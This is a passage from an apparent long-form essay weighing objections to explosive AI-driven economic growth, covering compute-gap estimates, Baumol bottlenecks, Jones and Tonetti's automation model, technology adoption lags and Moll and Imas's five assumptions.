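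Developers cross the gap by spending more, buying better chips and improving their algorithms. In Davidson's simulation, AI also takes over more and more of the research on chips and algorithms. The median crossing time is 3 years, and it exceeds 28 years in only 1% of the runs that reach full automation by 2100. The simulation leaves out data shortages and deployment delays.

Erdil and Besiroglu's limit of 30 to 40 years already allows for much slower progress. If spending stopped growing, and the computation a dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms each doubled only every 2.5 years, effective compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, an increase of ten orders of magnitude would take a little over 40 years.

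Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year instead of rising by the expected 30%. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would grow by ten orders of magnitude in about ten years. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

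That pace is unlikely to last for ten orders of magnitude. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that developers had increased training computation by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. He thought perhaps three or four remained before data centres, power supply and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. On *Epoch After Hours*, an Epoch AI podcast with Erdil and Besiroglu, the speakers expected a 10,000-fold increase, or four orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. That would match Davidson's best guess for the whole gap, but if the gap is ten orders of magnitude, slower improvements would have to cover most of it. Erdil also warns that many new algorithms work only at larger scales, so algorithms may improve more slowly once computation grows more slowly.

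### Text, messy work and robots

A single figure for effective compute also hides differences between kinds of work, though these look fairly small for text-only tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of evaluations by workers, finds that AI is improving across a wide range of such tasks at once. It projects that this improvement will continue over several years and leave few kinds of text work fully protected. The paper treats this as an especially fast scenario because it assumes AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

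AI's progress is more uneven in other computer work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed about half the time at software projects that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are cheap and easy to check. Yet 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that AI still struggles with complex real-world tasks, a weakness researchers have few good ways to measure. One experiment puts AI managers in charge of a real café, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. 80,000 Hours calls the difference between such messy work and clearly defined tasks one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI.

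The reply based on compute gaps is weakest for physical work. Davidson's definition of a cognitive task includes a plumber making sense of what they see, but not turning the wrench. His estimates are therefore of little use for predicting when someone will build a robot that can do the physical part of the job.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers what happens if physical tasks need orders of magnitude more computation than cognitive ones. In its numerical example, the world's AI computing capacity grows by 22% a year, so a thousandfold difference would delay the automation of physical work by about 35 years. If capacity instead doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia's AI chips has recently done, the delay would be about eight years. The paper assumes, rather than measures, how much computation physical work needs. Having enough computation would also not by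 itself supply the robots or the data to train them.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that expected dates for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus have moved from about 50 years away to about five. This includes questions with a robotics test. Even if AI passed such a test, robots would still be far from able to do most physical jobs cheaply.

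The same report cites a large expert survey that seems to support slow automation. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Machines could already do every task by the earlier date, so the 69-year gap is little evidence of how difficult the tasks are. The gap would have to come from slow deployment or from the wording of the questions, which can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition is the same.

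### How much gain a 40-year limit requires

Suppose Erdil and Besiroglu are right that automation would take at most 30 to 40 years. To produce growth of 30% a year by itself, automation would have to raise output about 2,600-fold if the gain arrived evenly over 30 years, or about 36,000-fold if it arrived evenly over 40. If ordinary growth of 3% a year continued alongside, the required gains would fall to about 1,100-fold and 11,000-fold.

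A 40-year transition therefore guarantees a year of explosive growth only if the total gain is around 10,000-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu mention gains of that size, but their illustration of how growth might unfold uses a 100-fold gain. If spread evenly, that gain would have to arrive within about 18 years to produce explosive growth. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a similar figure, writing that limits on land and energy would still permit explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less.

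The gain from automating only cognitive work could be much smaller. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited human-level AI would raise world output about sixfold if the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same. Growth would reach 30% a year only if that gain came within seven years.

### The value of the last tasks

These calculations spread the gain evenly over time, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect most of it to come near the end of automation. Automating the last few tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so a steady pace of automation can produce decades of slow growth followed by extremely fast growth.

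Consider an economy with a hundred equally important tasks, in which AI takes over one each year. The amount of work done on a task rises 100-fold once AI takes over, ρ is −1 (a σ of 0.5), and people who lose their tasks do not move to others. If a is the automated share of tasks, output compared with its starting level is

1/((1 − a) + a/100) = 1/(1 − 0.99a)

Over a century, a rises from 0 to 1 and output rises from 1 to 100. The table shows what happens in between, along with growth in a version where tasks depend on each other less (ρ = −0.5, or a σ of 2/3). Output in that version is 1/(1 − 0.9a)², which also rises 100-fold.

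| Year | Output if ρ = −1 | Growth that year if ρ = −1 | Growth that year if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times | 1% | 2% |
| 50 | 2 times | 2% | 3% |
| 90 | 9 times | 9% | 10% |
| 95 | 17 times | 17% | 13% |
| 97 | 25 times | 25% | 15% |
| 98 | 34 times | 33% | 16% |
| 99 | 50 times | 50% | 17% |
| 100 | 100 times | 99% | 19% |

With ρ at −1, output rises 25-fold in the first 97 years and then quadruples in the last three, the only years in which growth exceeds 30%. A century-long transition could therefore end in explosive growth, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue, but almost everyone alive at its start would die before that growth began.

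The surge also depends on automating nearly every task. If AI never learned the last five, growth would peak at about 17% and then stop, leaving output at 17 times its starting level.

In the version with ρ at −0.5, growth never exceeds 19%. Tasks depend on each other less in this version, so early automation adds more to output and the last tasks add less. Erdil and Besiroglu write that it is difficult to construct a scenario without explosive growth if full automation is possible, but this version is one. If AI took over two tasks a year instead of one, the transition would take fifty years, and growth in this version would exceed 30% in the last two.

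Letting people change jobs, as the formula for a one-time gain does, has a similar effect. With 95 tasks automated, there would be twenty times as many people on each of the other five. Output would be about 83 times its starting level, compared with 17 times if nobody moved. (With unlimited AI labour as well, the formula gives 400 times.)

But these moves bring the gain forward and leave less for the end. Full automation still raises output only about 100-fold, so growth in the hundred-year example peaks at around 10%, when nine tenths of the tasks are automated. If AI raised the work done on each task 10,000-fold, growth would become explosive again, reaching about 30% or more in each of the last eight years.

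The steady pace is a questionable assumption. According to the objection, the last tasks are by far the hardest, so automation should slow as it approaches them. Suppose nobody changes jobs, ρ is −1, and AI takes over 5% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth then never rises much above 5%, however close the economy gets to full automation. For growth to exceed 30%, AI would have to take over almost a quarter of the remaining tasks in a single year.

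Whether that is plausible depends on how fast effective compute grows. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in effective compute halved the number of remaining tasks, it would have to grow at least 2.4-fold a year. The recent rate of 10.7-fold a year would be more than enough, but the cautious projection of 1.7-fold a year would be too slow.

All these examples leave out the feedback from automation to research and investment, which makes the transition about 2.5 times faster in Davidson's simulations. This feedback could turn a slow transition into an explosive one if it began while many tasks remained to be automated.

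### Expecting a slow start

Erdil accepts the growth models but expects a long wait. In the March 2025 podcast, he thought it would take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. In the interview with Patel the following month, he predicted that AI would be able to do every remote job by around 2045, and Besiroglu's forecast was slightly earlier. Both were still convinced that explosive growth would come. They had just founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work.

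These dates are late by the standards of AI researchers, but Erdil's have been getting earlier. In November 2023 he expected AI that could do every remote job to be 40 years away. He shortened that to about 30 years in the March podcast and about 20 in his April essay, where he also gave a 30% chance that it would arrive within ten.

Erdil bases the 20-year figure mainly on revenue. He estimates that remote jobs worldwide pay roughly $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run exponential pace. He expects growth to slow before then, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom. As a cross-check, he calculates that spending $10 trillion a year on data centres could, in 20 years, buy about ten times the computing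 power of all human brains.

Revenue depends on how quickly customers adopt AI as well as on what AI can do, so this forecast combines slow automation with slow deployment. It also allows for little early acceleration. Erdil doubts that AI researchers alone could speed up progress very much, because they would need more chips and data for their experiments. He expects these to become abundant only after AI has automated much of the economy, when growth in output can pay for both.

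Revenue has also been the main reason for his revisions. In 2023 he expected the leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach $30–100 billion a year in revenue. By March 2025 he thought they would get there in 2028 or 2029.

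## How far would the tasks left to people hold output back?

Even if AI took over most tasks within a few years, the tasks left to people could limit the output of the whole economy. The more the automated tasks depend on those done by people, the tighter the limit would be.

### An economy in which half the tasks become free

Imagine an economy with two equally important kinds of work, office work and care work. The elasticity of substitution σ between them is 0.5, so neither can easily replace the other. Total output, compared with today, is

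1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

where a is the amount of office work and b the amount of care work, both compared with today. AI makes office work cheaper and cheaper. The carers carry on as before, so b stays at 1.

| Amount of office work | Total output | Share of spending on office work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 1% |
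| Unlimited | 2 times | 0% |

Output never more than doubles, even when office work is free and unlimited. Office work now costs almost nothing, so nearly all spending goes to care, even though carers are no worse at their jobs than before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Industries whose productivity rises slowly absorb a growing share of spending, and the whole economy's growth rate moves towards theirs. If carers become 0.5% more productive each year, output per person will eventually grow by 0.5% a year too, however fast AI improves.

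If all the office workers retrained as carers, output would reach four times its starting level. But that gain comes only once, and afterwards growth again depends on how quickly care improves.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, machines take over tasks on a set schedule. Each time they take over a task, people can concentrate on fewer tasks, but the existing machines have to cover more. They stressed that bottlenecks might hold growth back, but also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

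Computers have followed the pattern in the table. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that information technology's share of US private business income was about 3.7% before the dotcom boom and 4.3% at the boom's height. It is now about 3.0%, although firms use vastly more computing power. This is good evidence that computers and the rest of the economy depend on each other. It is weaker evidence about AI, because past computers needed a user, and AI that could do the user's job might not.

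### The value of unlimited cognitive work

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*) points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which calculation to run. Jones thinks AI may well speed up growth, but only after it has removed the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that hold output back.

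Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the gain from removing some of them. If a group of tasks that receives a share s of all spending becomes free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| What becomes free | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour | One third | 19% | 50% | 240% |

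Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and two recent papers that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on σ for tasks, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks.

The 19% gain from free and unlimited thinking is small partly because the formula assumes that displaced workers produce nothing. If they instead moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%. Over ten years, that would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, compared with 1.8 points if they stayed idle. The formula also leaves out extra investment and faster research, so it covers only the first effect of such a change.

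Taylor (2026), in *Growth Effects of AI*, reads Jones's essay as a strong case that AI will affect growth only modestly for a decade or two. Taylor discloses that he is the journal's managing editor. He reports the 19% figure for AI that replaces half of all inputs to the economy, not a third, and the formula does give 19% for half if σ is 0.2. These calculations cover only cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to work out how growth would develop as machines took over more and more of the remaining tasks.

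### What seventy years of automation contributed

In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. A firm that automates gradually switches when the machine costs exactly as much as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. The gains come later, because the machine keeps improving while people improve slowly. Growth in TFP is then

improvement common to all tasks + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

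TFP in US private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti attribute about −0.1 percentage points of that to improvement common to all tasks and the rest to machines, which they estimate improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people and received 35% of income.

To get these figures, they needed to know how many tasks firms had automated, which no official statistics record. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that had been essential since 1950 and that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far firms had automated each one by various dates. By its estimates, the automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. In 2023 people did 19% of the tasks but received 58% of the income, as one would expect if the remaining tasks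 were weak links.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. Better machines on the same tasks soon stop helping, so most of the growth came from using machines on new tasks.

This history depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate is half what ChatGPT estimated, the estimated gap between machines' and people's improvement shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation explains almost none of the growth. If σ is 0.5, automation accounts for 134% of TFP growth, which would mean everything else made the economy less productive. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how consistent the answers are.

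### Slow and fast scenarios

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume the economy spends a fixed share of output on research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

They run the model under two scenarios. In the slow one, machines improve as quickly as they have across US private business. In the fast one, every machine in the economy improves as quickly as those in the computer industry. The table gives the results from their March 2026 draft.

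| | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income compared with its earlier trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

They consider three possible endings at each speed. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the middle case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

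In the slow scenario, the three endings look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could tell before about 2100 whether an explosion was coming. Growth in the middle case would climb very gradually towards 19% a year. In the fast scenario, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks must stay human. Under a simplified equation in the paper's appendix, growth passes 30% only about three years before that point, so explosive growth would begin in the second half of the 2050s.

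The fast scenario is better read as an explosion roughly 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve as fast as computers have than as a forecast from today. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, which the United States has not sustained since then, and growth exceeds 6% by 2030. The model also describes only the United States, and growth of 30% in the world economy would probably take longer.

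The January draft had somewhat different numbers, with income 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. It included only the slow scenario, with a σ of 0.5. Growth exploded even in the middle case, although income took about 178 years to become infinite. Markus' Academy's summary covers a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, before the March draft added the fast scenario. The change between drafts altered whether growth ever explodes in the middle case but barely affected the projections for the next few decades. The slow start is therefore a much firmer result than the long-run outcome, provided that automation continues at its historical pace.

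The fast scenario has changed too. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Growth in this scenario is 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Taylor's description of the effects as modest fits the slow scenario but not this one.

### Objections to the assumed pace

AI researchers may find this unpersuasive because the equations contain little specific to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the January draft a very reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect rapid growth.

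Coey's main objections concern where new ideas come from and what they improve. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, so the hardest tasks to automate stay the hardest. Coey expects firms to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Jones's slides support this, noting that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns. But high rewards do not guarantee success. Hospitals and schools have for decades had strong reasons to save labour, and they still employ many people.

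Coey also argues that AI may change how research itself works. It could help scientists find and combine earlier results, which would keep ideas from getting harder to find so quickly, and it could help them choose better experiments. Jones and Tonetti's January draft roughly tests this idea. Adding a one-time 25% rise in research productivity to the automation already in the model puts income 22% above trend after twenty years, instead of 4% without it. They admit that the 25% is arbitrary, but in their model even a moderate improvement in research would greatly change the next two decades.

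Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. This might not change much, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they do cheaply enough, and investment already increases the number of machines. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they were good at the tasks that are now hardest for machines, which is the point in dispute. Another of Coey's proposals is to let people and machines work on the same task, so that better AI makes the remaining workers more productive. Then productivity could keep growing faster than 0.5% a year even at a task that always needs people.

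Coey gives no numbers and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. The March draft, dated 18 days after his post, addresses part of his complaint by adding the fast scenario. But it still has a single stock of ideas and no separate process by which AI improves AI.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The forecasts differ because the blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and reads Jones's slow scenario as putting this in the 2040s or later. The main evidence is the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete on a computer, which the blogger assumes will extend to physical work. The post gives far too little support for that assumption, since success at long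 software tasks is weak evidence of when a robot could cheaply rewire a house.

### Which tasks might stay human

Jones and Tonetti list examples of work that people may still do for decades: rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Rewiring is on the list because robots can't yet do it, so a better robot would take it off. But many fans would not pay to watch machines play sport, however well they played. Jones suggests that people may also choose human performers in music and the arts.

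A preference for human service could hold back measured growth even if factory output grew very fast. Growth in real GDP is roughly the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on it. If people spent 90% of their money on human services whose output grew by 1% a year, and the output of everything else doubled every year, GDP would grow by only about 11% a year. But at those same rates, GDP growth would stay below 30% only if human services made up more than 70% of all spending, including investment. An economy that was rapidly building power stations and robots would probably spend too much on them for human services to reach that share.

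*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that another task, checking AI's work, could be what limits growth. Suppose an engineer spends nine hours designing a bridge for every hour spent checking the design. If AI does all the designing, the engineer can check at most ten times as many designs in the same time.

This limit is real but probably not fixed. People could inspect a sample of the work, as factories already do, and checking one design in ten would allow a hundredfold increase. AI could also check other AI, although systems with similar training might miss the same mistakes. Where the law requires a person to take responsibility, the limit comes from the rules rather than from what AI can do. Checking would therefore hold output back most where errors do serious damage, are hard to spot and take a long time to show up, as in medicine.

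Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes instead that the tasks people keep would not hold growth back. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for growth to continue unhindered, and "supplementary" if it does not. As computing power increases, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. It may leave some supplementary work to people permanently, because the computers are more useful elsewhere. He suggests that much of the work people do now may not be needed for future growth and may never be automated (quoted in Fortune 2026).

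In this model, output eventually becomes the sum of what computers and people each contribute. For example, suppose each contributes 10 units and computing doubles every year, while people's contribution stays the same. Output goes from 20 to 30, 50 and 90 over three years. Growth speeds up from 50% to 80%, and people's share of output falls from half to a ninth. People still work and earn a wage, but they no longer limit growth.

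Restrepo's result depends on his starting assumption. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining AGI in economic terms and say his predictions are about a world with AGI and abundant computing. He does not show when that world will arrive, or that computing power will grow fast enough to produce 30% growth.

His distinction still exposes a weakness in Jones and Tonetti's treatment of permanent weak links. With σ below 1, their equations make every task essential, so an economy without professional sport would produce nothing. Real economies could plainly manage without it. A permanent human task limits growth only if other production needs it or if people insist on spending most of their money on it. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that sport and dementia care may stay human without slowing the construction of factories. Physical limits such as energy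 are more likely to constrain factories.

### Why speed matters most

Jones and Tonetti condense the middle case of their model, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, into a single measure of feedback. It is approximately

(people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

Growth eventually explodes if this number is above 1. They set people's improvement at 0.5% a year and the initial growth of output at 3%. The automation rate is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. The March draft gives the feedback for a σ of 0.3, and the other values below come from the same formula. (The January draft, with a σ of 0.5 and somewhat different inputs, put the feedback at 1.4.)

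| σ | Feedback if the automation rate is 1.7% (slow scenario) | Feedback if the automation rate is 4% (fast scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

At the historical pace, whether growth ever explodes depends on the elasticity, and economists cannot measure it accurately enough to say whether it would. At the computer industry's pace, growth would eventually explode whatever the elasticity, because the feedback would be 1.5 even if σ were close to zero. The elasticity would still affect how soon the explosion came and how much output rose beforehand.

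By contrast, the share of tasks that machines never take over hardly matters for most of this century in the slow scenario, but it determines whether very fast growth can last. Even if some tasks always need people, growth could still be explosive for a time. Under Jones and Tonetti's equations with a σ of 0.3, reducing the human share of tasks from today's 19% to 3%, with unlimited machine work on the rest, would raise output about 18-fold. Growth would average 30% a year if that gain took 11 years and 6% a year if it took 50.

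Whether explosive growth arrives by a given date therefore depends most on the speed of automation. Past data are also less helpful for settling this assumption than any other, because both of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios take their speeds from machines that could not learn new kinds of work by themselves.

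## How quickly do firms and governments take up a new technology?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Real firms often wait much longer. A hospital might own software that reads X-rays better than its radiologists and still employ them fifteen years later, because its insurer and patients expect a doctor's signature and its own procedures require one. The slow-deployment objection is that firms, regulators and customers will adopt AI too slowly for growth to explode, however soon AI can do the work.

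### Electric motors, adoption lags and the J-curve

The usual precedent is the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, Paul David (1990) looked to the history of electrification to explain why computers had done so little for American productivity. The first central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half only around 1919. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

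Much of the delay in electrifying factories came from the need for new buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because a factory could then spread out over one floor, arrange its machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. That usually required a new building, and few owners would abandon an old one that still worked. The industries that benefited early were mostly growing ones, which were building new plants anyway. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* puts the whole transition at 50 years, from the 1890s to the 1940s.

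In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. They estimated each country's adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in that country. The average lag was 45 years, but it was much shorter for recent inventions.

That average is a poor guide to how quickly firms will take up AI. It includes many poor countries, which received most technologies late, and it measures when a technology first arrived in a country, not how long it then took to spread. Generative AI has almost no lag on this measure, because people in most countries could open ChatGPT in a browser within months of its release. Any long delay will come later, as firms put it to use.

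Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why such a wait can look like failure in the statistics. A firm that adopts a new technology spends heavily on retraining staff, rewriting procedures and cleaning up data, but national accounts mostly don't count this as investment. Measured productivity therefore dips for some years, then climbs without an apparent cause when the hidden investment pays off, so its graph is shaped like a J. The economists used stock-market values to estimate how much hidden capital American firms had built up around computers and software. Counting it raised the level of TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

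Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures are poor evidence that AI will have little effect. They are also poor evidence of a coming boom, because a technology that never raises productivity produces weak figures too. The hidden gain from computers was also small by the standards of explosive growth. If all 15.9% had arrived in one decade, it would have added about 1.5 percentage points a year.

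### How slow adoption limits growth

A new technology usually spreads along an S-curve: slowly while few firms have it, faster once it has been shown to work, and slowly again among the last adopters. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb to show how this affects growth. Productivity grew faster while people were switching to electric light, but the boost to growth faded once nearly everyone had switched.

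How fast growth gets in between depends on the size of the gain and the speed of adoption. Suppose AI multiplies output by M wherever the economy adopts it, and adoption follows a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve. If adoption takes T years to go from 10% to 90% of the economy, growth from adoption alone peaks at a continuously compounded rate of

(ln 81 / T) × (√M − 1)/(√M + 1)

The table converts this to annual growth. The rates come from the formula, not from any study.

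| Adoption goes from 10% to 90% in | Peak growth if output rises 10-fold | Peak growth if output rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 57% | 104% |
| 10 years | 26% | 43% |
| 20 years | 12% | 20% |
| 30 years | 8% | 13% |
| 40 years | 6% | 9% |

The fraction containing M is always below 1, so the speed of adoption limits growth. If adoption takes more than about 17 years to go from 10% to 90%, growth stays below 30%, however much richer AI eventually makes the economy.

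Growth peaks at the same rate whether adopters' extra output simply adds to everyone else's or the parts of the economy depend on each other (with a σ of 0.5 and nobody changing jobs), but the peak comes later in the second case. With a 100-fold gain, it comes when 9% of the economy has adopted AI in the first case and 91% in the second. Other values of σ can raise the peak somewhat. With a σ of 2/3, a 100-fold gain and 20 years of adoption, growth would peak at about 26% instead of 20%.

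According to David's figures, electric motors went from just under 5% of factory power to about half in twenty years. This fits an adoption curve that takes about 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%. At that pace, even a 100-fold gain would produce no more than 13% growth a year. Deployment at the speed of electrification would therefore prevent explosive growth even if automation were fast.

But the formula leaves out reinvestment of the extra output and any further improvement in AI. It also assumes that each part of the economy converts in turn and that early adopters don't expand at the expense of the rest. People who expect fast deployment dispute that assumption and deny that AI will spread as slowly as a machine that needs a new building.

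### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, people and firms deciding to try those products, and the wider changes in jobs, organisations and laws that are needed to get the technology's full benefits. Invention can speed up a great deal without making the later stages much faster, because those depend on how quickly people and institutions change.

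In medicine and other work where mistakes do serious harm, safety concerns determine how quickly organizations adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two thirds of the cases. Developers can discover some failures of this kind only by cautiously using a system on real patients, and more computation doesn't speed up that process.

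Consumer uptake seems to contradict this picture. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, report that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that between August 2024 and November 2025, the share of adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36% to 50%, and the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% to 41%.

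Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the change. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Trying a chatbot is also free and takes a minute, while an early personal computer cost a family weeks of income. The uptake figures are good evidence that ordinary people are willing to use AI, but much weaker evidence that an insurance company will rebuild its claims department around it.

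A better reply is that AI able to learn a job would need less reorganisation than any earlier technology. A capable enough AI worker could read the company's files, use its email system, ask colleagues questions and take over from an employee who had left, without the firm changing its procedures. It could also write the training material and clean up the data, which make up much of the hidden investment behind the J-curve.

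This weakens the analogy with electrification, but only for AI that can learn a whole job as a new employee does. The conditional claim is about AI of that kind, so the historical delays are weaker evidence against it than against a forecast for the next ten years. Even then, an AI worker with the skills of an excellent surgeon would still need a medical licence and rules on who is liable when an operation goes wrong. Keeping existing procedures would also lose some of the gain, as it did for factory owners who put an electric motor where the steam engine had been.

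New firms could take business from those that are slow to adopt AI. If a bank takes fifteen years to change, its customers may move to one that has used AI since it opened. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that younger firms do use AI more. If firms built around AI initially produced 1% of output and doubled their output every year while all other firms' output stayed constant, total growth would be only 1% in the first year but would pass 30% in the seventh, even if none of the old firms adopted AI.

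Seven doublings in a row are easier to imagine in software than in hospitals or steel, where a newcomer needs land, equipment and permits. Total output would also grow more slowly if the new firms mainly took customers from old ones. Still, the example shows that surveys of the average firm can miss the start of explosive growth.

Besiroglu pointed out in the Asterisk debate that countries catching up with richer ones have grown at double-digit rates many times. These countries built factories, roads and ports quickly, so long delays are not inevitable. But their growth seldom went much above half the 30% threshold, and they could copy technologies and business methods that firms elsewhere had already worked out, while the first firms to run on AI workers will have no one to copy.

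AI researchers seem to expect a very long wait for deployment, but their answers are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 in one survey to 2116 in another a year later, so these estimates are weak evidence of how long deployment will take.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

In their September 2026 essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas argue that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. They deliberately take no position on 2080 or 2100. Moll has $40,000 at stake on a related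 claim in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*.

Moll and Imas ask readers to consider how much richer they expect to be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. At 30% a year, it would be about 50 times as rich after 15 years.

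The exercise is a useful check on people who mention double-digit growth casually, but it isn't evidence that such growth won't happen. A 50-fold gain would sound absurd to people who have spent their lives in an economy growing at 2%, whether or not AI could produce it.

They also accept that standard growth models permit an explosion. In their view, though, double-digit growth in practice depends on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

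1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The history of slow adoption is relevant mainly to the assumption that automation will be fast. Electricity, for example, was available for decades before most of the economy ran on it, and the ceiling in the table applies directly to such delays.

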